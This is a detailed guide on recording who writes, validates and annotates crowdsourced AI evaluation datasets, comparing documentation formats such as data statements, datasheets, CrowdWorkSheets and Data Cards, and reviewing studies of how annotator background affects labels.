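# Documenting contributor demographics in crowdsourced AI evaluation datasets

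## Who makes an evaluation dataset, and what a record of them contains

An evaluation dataset is a set of prompts or questions, often with reference answers or labels, that people use to test an AI system. In the simplest case, a developer runs the system on every item, compares its output with the accepted answers, and publishes the share that match as a score. People supply most of the material. They write the questions, remove bad ones and decide which answers count as correct. Anyone whose writing or judgement enters the dataset in this way, paid or unpaid, is a contributor. Contributor demographics are the social characteristics that contributors report, such as age, gender, ethnicity, country and first language. Some dataset makers publish a summary of these characteristics, called a contributor profile, but many publish little or nothing. Researchers have proposed standard forms for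 such summaries, including the data statement and the datasheet.

### From prompt writer to accepted answer

In an invented example, a dataset tests whether chatbots give sensible everyday advice. A prompt writer (a contributor who composes test items) in Lagos types: "My neighbour brought us a pot of stew when my father died. Do I give the pot back empty?" She is thinking of her own family's custom of always putting something in a pot before returning it.

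The item then goes to a validator, a contributor who checks, corrects or rejects what others wrote. This one is a graduate student in Toronto who works for a data vendor. Prompts are supposed to be short under the guidelines, so he cuts the mention of the father's death. Five annotators on a crowdwork site then see the shortened question with two possible answers. Annotators are contributors who label or rate items or model outputs, and these five all live in the United States. Four choose "Yes, just wash it first" and one chooses the answer that suggests a small gift. The research team treats the majority answer as correct, so a chatbot that answers as the woman in Lagos would have answered loses the point.

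If the dataset's web page includes the line "written by contributors in twelve countries", that line can be accurate and still omit the five people who settled the answer, even though nobody here was careless.

Projects divide the roles in different ways. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes a creativity experiment, not a test set, but it gives unusually clear profiles of the people in two roles, writers and raters. The two groups differed so much that a profile of the writers would badly misdescribe the raters. The researchers recruited 644 people on Prolific, a site where paid participants sign up for studies, to write metaphors. The writers had a mean age of 36.1, about half (326) had a native language other than English, and 12% were Asian. The raters, a separate group of 351 people, were all native English speakers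 with a mean age of 42.3, and 3% were Asian.

For *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual test for web-browsing agents, the core team picked validators from among the question writers who had consistently done good work. It also made every writer who contributed significantly a co-author of the paper, so the same person could be a question writer, validator and author.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) names one more role, the curator, who selects what goes into a dataset by choosing documents, search terms or people to interview. In the invented example, the curators are the researchers who decided that a test of everyday advice should cover neighbours and who wanted short prompts. Some datasets have no human prompt writer. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating and improving the safety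 of language models, and found that 21 of the 102 released since 2023 consisted entirely of items that language models had generated. People can contribute to such a dataset only as curators, validators or annotators.

The phrase "the contributors" is therefore ambiguous. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,603 papers on natural language processing and counted 2,667 annotation tasks, treating each task as its own unit because one paper may use different annotators for different tasks. A contributor profile is likewise hard to use unless it names the role it describes.

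### Why the reader of a score would want to know

An evaluation score measures how closely a system's answers match the judgments of particular people, on questions that they or others thought worth asking. Bender and Friedman write that the characteristics of test data affect what a researcher can measure about a system's performance.

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) provides some direct evidence on the answer side. It found that raters' judgements of the safety of conversations between people and a chatbot differed significantly between geographic regions and between annotation platforms. The study was exploratory and only partly experimental, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a team that hired raters from another region or platform could have ended up with different labels and a different score for the same chatbot.

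The limits of a dataset's questions are often visible from their language alone. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of the 144 safety datasets they reviewed were only in English. *SPHERE* (2025), a proposal for documenting evaluations of human-AI systems, observes more generally that the social position of a benchmark's creators shapes the benchmark.

How much it matters who contributed depends on the item. It makes little difference who wrote the answer to an arithmetic problem. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, a survey of ethical problems in crowdsourced annotation, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) contrast asking whether an image contains a human face, which has a correct answer, with asking whether a text is offensive, which has no universally correct one. They also warn against drawing this distinction too confidently, since even annotations of medical texts vary with the annotators' background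 and experience.

### Where contributors come from

The usual term, crowdsourcing, has at least two meanings. *Position* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), a review of 135 image and text datasets whose makers present them as diverse, uses it for any material that people outside the research team produce for the purpose of building a dataset. By that definition, the 32 volunteers in four countries who supplied unpaid video for EPIC-KITCHENS are a crowd. Kunilovskaya and colleagues use the narrower, everyday sense of workers from a crowdsourcing platform, and file students, hired assistants and colleagues under "other". A student volunteer therefore counts as crowdsourced only under the first definition, so it helps to ask for the actual source.

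Open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk offer small paid tasks to anyone who has registered. Requesters there often select workers by quality metrics rather than background, as Denton and colleagues point out, and the platforms' design encourages them to treat workers as interchangeable. A vetted panel is a smaller pool of people who have passed a test. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark on physical social norms, researchers gave a paid qualification task to 350 people on Prolific, and the 33% who passed went on to validate items. Of the annotators, 58% were White. Because a filter that removes two thirds of a pool can change its demographics, the more useful profile is of the people who passed.

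Experts are often recruited through vendors, which are companies that find and manage contributors for a client. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) documents its experts' qualifications in detail. Vendors vetted them through skill assessments, interviews and a review of their past employers. The pool had 49 experts across 12 industries, with an average of about ten years of professional experience. However, Zhao and colleagues describe how using a third party separates those who commission a dataset from those who collect it, and how knowledge of the recruitment process gets lost as a result.

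Volunteers tend to come from the researchers' existing networks. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025) relied on 30 unpaid evaluators recruited through mailing lists, LinkedIn and direct contact. The researchers had approached 53% of them directly, and 97% had a graduate-level education or a doctorate.

Finally, researchers write some evaluation datasets themselves. Röttger and colleagues found that people had written 70 of the 144 safety datasets by hand, and that these people were mostly the researchers who wrote the accompanying papers. The contributor profile of such a dataset therefore describes a research group rather than an anonymous crowd.

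### Four kinds of information about people

A record of contributors can cover how the team recruited them, their expertise, what languages they speak and how well, and their demographics. Two studies that report all four show that each kind of information reveals little about the others. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) had annotators compare human and AI tutors. *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025) is about how people and language models perceive dementia.

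| | *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* | *Dementia Through Different Eyes* |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Prolific: 21 people, then 7 men and 7 people aged 50 or older to balance the group | Advertisement in student WhatsApp groups |
| Expertise | Some teaching experience (a requirement for the first 21) | No experience of caring for someone with dementia |
| Language | Fluent English (a requirement for the first 21) | English as a second or third language, self-rated as proficient |
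| Demographics | 21 women, 14 men; 20 Black, 11 White; ages 20 to 74 | 16 women, 11 men; ages 22 to 36 |

Papers often substitute one kind of information about annotators for another. Bender and Friedman observed that when authors characterise annotators at all, they usually call them experts or crowdworkers. "Expert" describes expertise and "crowdworker" describes recruitment, so a nurse who takes tasks on Prolific is both. Even the careful audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues does something similar. Its coding rules count annotators as native speakers if a paper reports an ethnicity that fits the language of the task. Guessing language from ethnicity would go wrong for the daughter of Korean emigrants who grew up in São Paulo and never learned to read Korean. The guess is understandable, since the audit found that papers reported recruitment for 90.4% of tasks but language proficiency for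 24.0%.

Lived experience is hard to classify because it resembles expertise, but people tend to infer it from demographics. Denton and colleagues argue that it can be a form of expertise, noting that women experience more sexual harassment online than men and that, among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely to identify it as such. But they add that lived experience does not always follow demographic lines, citing feminist and antiracist activists, whose knowledge improved the labelling of hate speech.

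*Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports an attempt to record lived experience separately. The researchers used screening questions to recruit 104 annotators on Prolific, 52 with lived experience of the topic at hand (immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality) and 52 without. They then asked each annotator directly whether they had such experience. The answers matched the screening results for 97 people. The other seven had been recruited as lacking lived experience but said they had it, and five of them were among the 12 annotators recruited as lacking it for the religion topic. The screening questions were narrower than the direct one. This is a good reason not to copy a recruitment filter into the record as if it were the contributor's own answer.

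### What the record leaves out, and why

If a reader looks up the dataset with the question about the pot and finds nothing on its annotators, the team may never have collected the information. A team that does not plan for annotators' backgrounds has little reason to ask about them. For *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices*, Kapania and Taylor (2023) interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44. These practitioners had thoughtful views on annotator diversity but rarely designed dataset production to account for it, which they attributed to operational barriers.

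Or the team may have collected the information and withheld it. Bender and Friedman accept privacy as a reason to withhold it, especially for small groups. In a group of five annotators, a colleague might recognise someone from their age and ethnicity. Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges instead of exact values where that would help.

When demographic information about contributors is published, it is usually as a summary. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) includes tables of its 61 evaluators by age band, education level and nationality (from 21 from the United Kingdom and 15 from the United States down to one each from Kenya and Romania). Such tables do not show which evaluator made which judgement. If they are too coarse, they can also hide imbalances within subgroups. Of the 30 volunteers in *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers*,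 70% were women, but the published breakdown by language shows that all 14 Arabic evaluators were women and both Vietnamese evaluators were men.

The fullest form is per-item publication, where each question or label is listed with a code for its contributor and that person's characteristics. A reader of the invented dataset could then look up who chose the small gift. Denton and colleagues suggest that dataset makers consider publishing both aggregate statistics on their annotators and the individual responses to each item. Publishing both would still fall short of the fullest form if nothing linked each response to the characteristics of the person who gave it.

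When a dataset's record leaves contributor demographics blank, readers cannot tell whether the information was never collected or was collected but withheld. Nor can they infer that the contributors were alike, since the blank could stand for forty writers from twenty countries or three doctoral students who share an office. Kunilovskaya and colleagues similarly decline to treat missing reporting on annotation practices in general as evidence that a practice was absent. Bender and Friedman argue from their own case studies that stating that the information is unavailable is better than leaving a blank, because the reader at least learns that someone considered the question.

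### Diverse, inclusive, representative

Descriptions of datasets often use "diverse", "inclusive" and "representative" interchangeably. A group of contributors is diverse if its members differ on named characteristics. A dataset has inclusive coverage if the groups or cultures it should serve are present in it, in any proportion. A group of contributors is representative if its composition matches that of a named target population on stated characteristics. The target population is the people for whom the test result is supposed to hold.

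If 90% of the target population speaks language A and 10% speaks language B, a panel with five speakers of each is diverse and inclusive with respect to language, but not representative. A panel with nine speakers of A and one of B is representative on that single characteristic, but everything it contains about speakers of B comes from one person.

The literature uses "diverse" more loosely. Zhao and colleagues found five meanings of the word in their 135 datasets. The most common, with 58 datasets, was variety in the content of the items. Only two datasets were diverse in the sense of having annotators from varied backgrounds. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) repeats the complaint that the intended meaning is not always clear. In *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020) reserve "diversity" for characteristics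 tied to differences in social power, such as gender and race. They call other variety, such as a mix of left-handed and right-handed people on a panel, "heterogeneity".

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes three uses of "representative". The word can describe a sample that matches the population's proportions, or one that covers the population's range without matching its proportions. It can also be a bare assertion with no reasoning behind it, as in a dataset's documentation that declared a sample of Wikipedia passages "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses the word more carefully. It refers to "representative communities", with more than 150 people recruited from each of several cultural communities, but states that the aim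 was sufficient coverage of the variation within each community, not exact population representativeness. In this report's terms, that is a claim of inclusive coverage.

Mitchell and colleagues define inclusion as how well the available options fit the person looking at them, which is a stricter standard than presence alone. In their example, a set of pictures of construction workers shows several genders, but only the men look like people at work on a modern site. The women appear as toys, clip art or historical nostalgia. The woman in Lagos is in a similar position, because a count of contributors would include her, but a chatbot that gives her answer loses the point.

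## Choosing a documentation format

Dataset makers can describe their contributors using one of several published formats. Each is a fixed list of headings, questions or fields, and the formats differ in which contributors they cover. A format for an evaluation dataset should cover everyone in the example of the neighbour's pot: the prompt writer, the validator, the five annotators and the researchers.

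Version 3 of the data statement comes closest to covering the demographics of all contributors. Most alternatives have a place to describe annotators but little room for other contributors, and several list no demographic characteristics.

### Data statements

Bender and Friedman took the idea of the data statement from psychology and medicine, where researchers must give standard information about the populations they study. Version 1, from 2018, has a nine-part long form, with two parts about people, and a summary of 60 to 100 words for papers that reuse the dataset.

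In their usage, a speaker is anyone who produced language in the dataset, even in writing, so the woman in Lagos counts as one. The entry for speakers lists age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, the number of speakers, and any disordered speech (speech affected by a physical condition). The entry for annotators lists the first five plus training in linguistics or another relevant discipline, and it also covers whoever wrote the annotation guidelines. Curators appear only as an example of what a team might add under "Other".

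*Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes the workshop behind Version 2, held on Zoom over three days in May 2020 with 38 practitioners from 16 countries and 29 datasets. Participants interviewed one another about their datasets and drafted data statements from the answers. The organisers then reviewed the drafts for problems with the form. For instance, participants tended to put general background in the first entry, and those with translation data needed to describe two languages where the form had room for one.

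Next, the organisers compared their revised form with datasheets, question by question. They made five further changes as a result, but none to the entries on speakers and annotators, so datasheets evidently covered little about contributor demographics that the form lacked.

*A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major, 2021) sets out the resulting fifteen entries. Both lists of characteristics now include proficiency in the language of the data, "first language(s)" replaces "native language", and the annotator list includes the number of annotators. If a dataset's speakers had different roles, such as interviewers and interviewees, the guide requires the demographics of each role to be reported separately.

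McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, extended that rule to annotators, giving translators and labellers as their example. Their Version 3 also changes "speakers" to "language users" and lists disordered sign alongside disordered speech, following McMillan-Major's dissertation on what dataset makers can learn from Deaf and Indigenous communities. Otherwise its lists of characteristics match those of Version 2. McMillan-Major and Bender tell authors to use demographic categories that the community has determined, and recommend drafting the statement before collecting data.

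In a Version 3 statement, the woman in Lagos would go under language users and the five crowdworkers under annotators. The validator is harder to place because McMillan-Major and Bender define an annotator as someone who assigns annotations to the raw language data, and he cut words from the data itself. The rule about separate roles gives an author good grounds to list him as a second kind of annotator, but no heading is specifically for validators, so a careless author could leave him out.

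Under both guides, documentation for a dataset that consists entirely of machine-written text should give the demographics of the people whose language went into the generating system's training data, if that information is available. An outside team that used a commercial chatbot will usually have to report that it is unavailable. The guides allow this, as long as the team states explicitly what is missing.

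### Datasheets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) adapted a practice from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. They circulated a draft in March 2018 and revised it over about two years, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies try to fill it in. The final version, from December 2021, covers a dataset from the reasons for creating it to its maintenance.

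The questions about people in "Datasheets for Datasets" mostly concern responsibility, payment and consent. Gebru and colleagues ask who created the dataset and for whom, who funded it, who helped collect the data (for example, students, crowdworkers or contractors), how those people were paid, and whether the individuals concerned consented. The questions on labelling cover whether the data was labelled, whether the raw data was kept and whether the labelling software is available, but not who did the labelling. A datasheet could therefore be complete while recording only that the five annotators were crowdworkers and what their hourly rate was.

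*Datasheets for Datasets* may prompt a team to report contributor demographics, but its questions don't ensure it. It treats any dataset containing text by people as one that relates to people, and asks whether such a dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender, and how they are distributed. A team that released its prompts without demographic codes could truthfully answer no. It also asks whether a sample is representative of a larger set, but this question is about the items, not the contributors. A random sample of 500 from 10,000 prompts would count as representative even if three people in one office had written all 10,000.

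Two published datasheets show how much the answers can vary. *KorNAT* (2024) is a benchmark of how well language models match Korean social values and common knowledge. For the social values part, GPT-3.5-Turbo generated questions, people refined them, and a survey supplied the proportions of answers against which to judge a model, so it matters who responded. The datasheet's answer about who took part in the collection is that "human workers" refined questions and participated in a survey. That answer alone does not show whether the respondents were Korean, though a paper may well describe such people elsewhere.

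*A View From Somewhere* (2023), a vision dataset built around human judgements of faces, has much fuller answers on the same form. Annotators could live anywhere but had to get at least two of three English questions right. They earned 15 US dollars an hour for all later tasks, whether or not their work passed quality checks. They also agreed to have their age, gender identity, nationality and ancestry published. This detail appears under the question about consent because the form has no question about annotators' demographics.

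Gebru and colleagues do not present their questions as complete. They write that teams with language data can add Bender and Friedman's questions to a datasheet, which would fill most of this gap.

### CrowdWorkSheets

Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, wrote a supplement for crowdsourced annotation, from the wording of the task to the upkeep of the released data. Six of their questions concern the selection of annotators:

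1. Whose perspectives did the team want to favour, and how did it find them?
2. Whose perspectives would be harmful to include, and how did it screen them out?
3. Did it use sociodemographic characteristics to select annotators?
4. What aggregated sociodemographic statistics does it have on the pool?
5. Does it have reason to believe that such characteristics affected the annotations, and why or why not?
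6. Does the pool include the communities that a model trained on the data may affect?

The original wording of the fourth question begins "If you have any", so a team that never asked its annotators about themselves can legitimately skip it. The question also names no characteristics, so a team can answer it by reporting only how many annotators came from each country.

CrowdWorkSheets is stronger on reasons and procedure. One of its later questions is how individual responses relate to the final labels. In the pot example, an honest answer would at least show that a majority vote had overruled the annotator who chose the small gift.

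Díaz and colleagues fill in their form for a hypothetical dataset of 20,000 tweets rated for toxicity. The imaginary team screened for people with experience of online harassment, aimed for rough gender balance, and made sure at least 10% of annotators were over 65. Under statistics, the team reports that women and people of colour make up a larger share of its pool than of the platform, but it gives no head counts and refers readers to the released dataset for breakdowns. Díaz and colleagues say their answers are not prescriptive, but a busy team might easily take them as the standard to meet.

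Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (2023) published their CrowdWorkSheets answers with *Segment Anything*, a project on outlining the objects in a picture. They worked with 130 annotators, all in Kenya, and judged that the annotators' sociodemographic characteristics had not meaningfully affected the data. These answers address the questions but describe the annotators only by number and country.

The team may well be right. *Segment Anything* is a vision dataset built mainly for training models, and a person's age or religion probably has little effect on where they see the edge of a bicycle. But the same two sentences would also complete the form for a test of everyday advice, where the annotators' country could determine which answer counts as correct. Anyone reviewing a completed form should therefore focus mainly on the answer to "why or why not".

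### Data Cards

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed the *Data Cards* format over 24 months with 12 teams at a large technology company, and the work produced 22 cards. A Data Card is a grid of blocks, each with a title, a question and space for an answer, either in prose or from set choices. The choices for the data's source include paid crowdsourcing, volunteer crowdsourcing, vendor collection and "unknown".

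The template covers 31 themes. Rating, labelling and validation are separate themes, so the work of the validator in Toronto has its own heading, although that theme covers how validation worked rather than who did it. Another theme is the social, cultural, geopolitical or economic representation of people in the dataset.

Pushkarna and colleagues use sensitive human attributes to show how questions can go from general to specific. The first question is a checklist of attributes, including race, gender, language, religion, age and disability. The second is whether the team collected each attribute on purpose or someone could merely infer it from the data. The third is why the dataset includes these attributes and how that might affect its use. Teams found this third kind of question the hardest to answer, because they had to write down what they knew but had never put into words.

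Their observations of people filling in the cards apply to any format. Teams often started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template, and so copied errors in the original card as well as answers that were wrong for the new dataset. When people were unsure of an answer, they wrote "N/A", which is no more informative than a blank.

Pushkarna and colleagues assigned each new data card two reviewers who did not know the dataset. The reviewers' first comments were too vague to act on. Their feedback was more useful after the team gave them a rubric with five dimensions and asked for evidence behind each rating and a suggested next step.

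In one case, a card for an image dataset showed that nearly 40% of the labels for perceived age were "unknown". The reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable, and the discussion moved on to how annotators had decided when to use the label. McMillan-Major and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about outsiders from their workshop, and recommend that someone from outside the project interview a team member, using each entry in the data statement as a question. For an evaluation dataset, questions from an outsider, such as who checked the data, are probably more useful than another field on the form.

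### Dataset cards and machine-readable fields

On Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets, each dataset has a description page called a dataset card. The template has free-text sections for the people who produced the source data and for the annotators. Prompt writers fit under the first, but there is no section for validators. Tags at the top of the card can record whether annotations came from crowdworkers, experts or machines, but a card with all these tags filled in can still contain no demographics.

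Croissant, a metadata standard from the engineering consortium MLCommons, describes datasets in a form that software can read. Version 1.0 of its responsible-AI extension has a field named annotatorDemographics, alongside others for the annotation platform and the number of annotations per item. The extension has no equivalent field for the demographics of prompt writers or validators. The annotatorDemographics field holds text, so a program can confirm that it has been filled in but not that an answer such as "various" is too vague.

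*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) is a template for documenting language-model benchmarks, with headings for purpose, data, methodology, risks and legal matters. It has an entry for annotation under data but none for contributor demographics, so a team that wants to include them would have to add them to the data section.

McMillan-Major and colleagues argue against automating data statements, because writing one by hand makes authors think about their data and a form designed for software would be harder for people to read. They make an exception for standard language codes, which allow a program to find the languages that a catalogue of datasets lacks. The same reasoning seems to favour a few demographic fields, which would let someone count how many of a thousand datasets had prompt writers in West Africa without reading every statement. A team can meet both needs by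 writing the prose first and then copying the counts into the fields.

### What publication venues require

All of these formats are voluntary unless someone requires them. Authors who submit to the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) must complete its Responsible NLP Checklist. One question is whether they reported the annotators' "basic demographic and geographic characteristics", and its wording treats the annotators as "the source of the data". They answer yes, no or not applicable, and either point to the relevant part of the paper or explain their answer.

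The question leaves "basic" undefined. It also mentions only annotators, although "the source of the data" would describe a prompt writer better. The team in the pot example could answer yes after reporting that its five annotators live in the United States, without mentioning the woman in Lagos. Audits of published papers can show whether the checklist has changed what papers report.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a separate track for datasets and evaluations. According to McMillan-Major and colleagues, in 2021 and 2022 the track recommended that authors use datasheets, data statements or data nutrition labels (a brief format modelled on food labels). By 2025 it required Croissant metadata for new datasets, but a Croissant file can be valid without any contributor demographics. The rules change with each annual call, so a team submitting in 2026 should check that year's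 call to see whether the responsible-AI fields are compulsory as well as the core ones.

### The formats compared

| Format | Roles covered | Characteristics named | Writers and validators apart? | Answers | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement, Version 3 | Language users; annotators, including guideline developers | Age, gender, race/ethnicity, socioeconomic status, first language, proficiency; also disordered speech or sign (language users) and training (annotators) | Yes, if the author lists validators as an annotator role | Free text | Interview by an outsider recommended |
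| Datasheet | Creators; people who collected the data | Age and gender, as examples of subpopulations in the data | No | Free text | None built in |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Annotators | None | No | Free text | None built in |
| Data Card | People in the data; rating, labelling and validation as processes | Race, gender, age and others, in a sample question | Validation has its own theme | Free text and set choices | Two reviewers per card during development |
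| Hugging Face dataset card | Source data producers; annotators | None | No place for validators | Free text and tags | None built in |
| Croissant responsible-AI fields | Annotators | None | No | Text in named fields | Software checks the format only |
| BenchmarkCard | Annotation as a process | None | No | Short text under fixed headings | None built in |
| ACL checklist | Annotators | "Basic demographic and geographic characteristics" | No | Yes, no or not applicable, with a pointer or reason | Reviewers see the answers |

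Version 3 of the data statement, with an added entry for validators, is the best starting point for a test set of written prompts. A team that had crowdworkers decide the answers should also add the questions on disagreement from CrowdWorkSheets. If the hosting site requires a card and the conference requires a metadata file, the team can fill in both from the same record.

### A short record for a 500-prompt test set

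The record below describes a hypothetical test of everyday advice in English. In this version, the prompt writer's answer is the accepted one. Validators may edit or reject a prompt but may not change its answer, so the dataset has no annotators.

| | Prompt writers | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 40 | 8; none of them also wrote prompts |
| Task | Wrote 560 prompts, each with a reference answer | Checked all 560, one validator per prompt; rejected 60, and edited 85 of the 500 they kept |
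| Recruitment | Paid online panel, open to adults living in Nigeria, Ghana or Kenya | Graduate students at a university in Toronto, paid by the hour |
| Country of residence | Nigeria 16, Ghana 14, Kenya 10 | Canada 8 |
| Age | 18–29: 17; 30–49: 15; 50 or older: 6; no answer: 2 | Between 23 and 34 |
| Gender | Women 21, men 17, no answer 2 | Collected but withheld, because the group is small |
| First language | Twi 11, Yoruba 9, Swahili 7, English 6, another language 7 | English 5, another language 3 |
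| Proficiency in English | All rated themselves fluent, a condition of joining | All rated themselves fluent |
| Ethnicity and socioeconomic status | Not asked | Not asked |
| Relevant experience | All live in the country they wrote about | None had lived in Nigeria, Ghana or Kenya |
| Spread of the work | The 10 most active writers produced 230 of the final 500 prompts | Two validators checked 300 of the 560 prompts |
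| Source of the information | Contributors' own answers to a questionnaire, March 2026 | The same questionnaire |

*Curators:* three researchers in Toronto chose the topics and set the length limit. The team did not collect their demographics.

*Check:* a colleague from outside the project compared every count with the questionnaire data and asked about each gap.

A team might be tempted to leave out the entry on the validators' experience because it is the least flattering. Some of the 60 rejected prompts may have seemed odd only to people who had never lived in the countries concerned, and a reader who notices this can ask to see the rejected prompts.

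## Deciding which characteristics to record

The hypothetical record includes contributors' first language and country of residence, but not their ethnicity or socioeconomic status. Every team has to leave something out, because long questionnaires tire people and many countries restrict by law the collection of sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity and religion.

A characteristic is worth recording if it could change the prompts people write or the labels they give. For example, if a team can't think of any test item that two contributors of different religions would plausibly write or label differently, it can leave religion off the questionnaire.

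Almost no contributor characteristic is worth recording for a question like "What is 17 times 23?", because almost none could change the prompt or the accepted answer. Residence can change the prompt in a word problem, since a writer in Nairobi will probably price mangoes in shillings, but it doesn't change how the answer should be marked. Contributors' backgrounds can change both the prompt and the accepted answer when the question is whether a joke is offensive, whether a chatbot's reply is safe, or whether to return a neighbour's pot empty.

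Which characteristics to record depends on the test's purpose as well as its subject. Denton and colleagues point out that some datasets of offensive text are meant to capture a platform's written policy, and that their makers may want annotators to set aside their own experience. For such a dataset, the annotators' training in the policy is probably more informative than their age. Denton and colleagues also advise considering the communities that a model will affect most when choosing annotators. A team that follows this advice needs a question that shows whether members of those communities took part.

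### Evidence from annotators

The POPQUORN dataset allows a comparison across four kinds of task. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people on Prolific, recruited to match the US population on sex, age and race. Each person did one task: rating how offensive Reddit comments were, finding the answer to a question in a passage, rewriting work emails to sound more polite, or rating the politeness of emails.

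For three of the tasks, Pei and Jurgens estimated how much each group differed from a baseline group, controlling for the other characteristics and the item. The baselines were men, Asian people, people aged 18 to 25 and people with a high school degree.

| | Offensiveness (262 people, scale of 1 to 5) | Finding answers (459 people, score of 0 to 1) | Politeness (506 people, scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
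| Gender | Women: no clear difference; non-binary people: −0.24 | Women: −0.03 | Women: −0.04 |
| Race | Black: +0.18; White: −0.10; Hispanic: −0.41 | Black: −0.09; White: −0.06; Hispanic: −0.15 | Black: +0.19; White: +0.06; Hispanic: no clear difference |
| Age | 60–64: +0.31; over 65: +0.12; 25–39: −0.14 to −0.19 | 40–59: +0.07 to +0.12 | All older groups: +0.08 to +0.31 |
| Education | No clear difference | Graduate degree: +0.06 | College degree: −0.15; graduate degree: −0.14 |

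Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than White annotators did, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. Pei and Jurgens deliberately included many borderline comments, where they expected background to matter most, so the gap might be smaller in a typical sample. Black annotators also gave higher ratings for politeness, as did people in their early sixties. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how people use the scale rather than what they find rude.

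The middle column shows that scores can differ between demographic groups even on a supposedly objective task. The score measures how closely the words a person highlighted overlapped with a reference answer. Pei and Jurgens link the gaps to unequal education and economic opportunity in the United States. They also found that people who lost marks had often located the right answer but highlighted too much text. In a test like this, I expect a better answer key to help more than a different mix of annotators.

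The statistics raise a more serious doubt. Each annotator rated 50 comments, and the analysis allowed for differences between comments but not between individual annotators. Fifty ratings from one unusually lenient person therefore counted much like single ratings from 50 lenient people. When Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with a separate term for each annotator, no overall difference between demographic groups remained. They got the same result with ratings from 1,385 people in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a set of social media comments.

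The method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so this result does not prove that the groups were alike. Two narrower effects remained in POPQUORN. Hateful words affected ratings more the older the annotators were, and men and women responded differently to comments that named particular people. Age seems to matter much more for some comments than for others, which is a reason to think about the items before listing characteristics.

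*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. One part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 people in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 American annotators. The team later removed 19 of these annotators for poor work, leaving 104.

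Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts together, with 252 annotators and a term for each of them. The results differed by characteristic:

- **Race or ethnicity:** it had no clear effect by itself, apart from a merged "other" group of seven people.
- **Gender:** a difference between men and women probably existed, but its size was uncertain and seemed to depend on ethnicity. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White annotators of either gender.
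- **Age:** it had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One passage has older annotators giving fewer "safe" ratings, and another has younger annotators giving more "unsafe" ones. That justifies recording age but not predicting who will be stricter.
- **Education:** it made little difference except among Indigenous annotators, of whom there were only ten. Those with at most a high school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to report unsafe content, but the plausible range ran from 0.79 to 15.71.

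Ratings also depended on the severity of the conversation. Indigenous annotators had an estimated 20% chance of rating a conversation "unsafe" if experts had called it benign, and a 53% chance if experts had called it extreme. For White annotators, the estimated chance rose by only 11 percentage points.

Homan and colleagues show how content matters with a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 23 Black annotators, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White annotators. The example is hand-picked, and a gap this large on a few conversations could almost disappear in an average over hundreds. But a team whose test includes even a few such conversations has good reason to record race.

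Contributors' training may matter as much as their demographics. In the smaller part of DICES, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority view for 34% of conversations. The experts were usually stricter, calling 30% of all conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe and doing the reverse for 4%. These experts write the guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so their jobs would be more useful to record than their ages.

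### Evidence from prompt writers

All these results concern people judging text that someone else wrote. Aroyo and colleagues describe the people who wrote the DICES conversations only as "human agents", and cite an earlier paper for how the conversations were collected. The POPQUORN task closest to prompt writing had 257 people produce 2,346 rewritten emails. Pei and Jurgens claim that background affected all four tasks, but their main text does not compare the rewritten emails by demographic group.

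There is better evidence that individual writers leave recognisable habits in a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets written by crowdworkers, whom it calls annotators and this report calls prompt writers. A few people had written most of the items, especially in the two smaller datasets. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and the most active writer wrote 24% of them.

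Geva and colleagues first gave a language model the writer's identity along with each question, which evidently helped it predict the answer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and by one to two points on the other two datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily have been due to chance.

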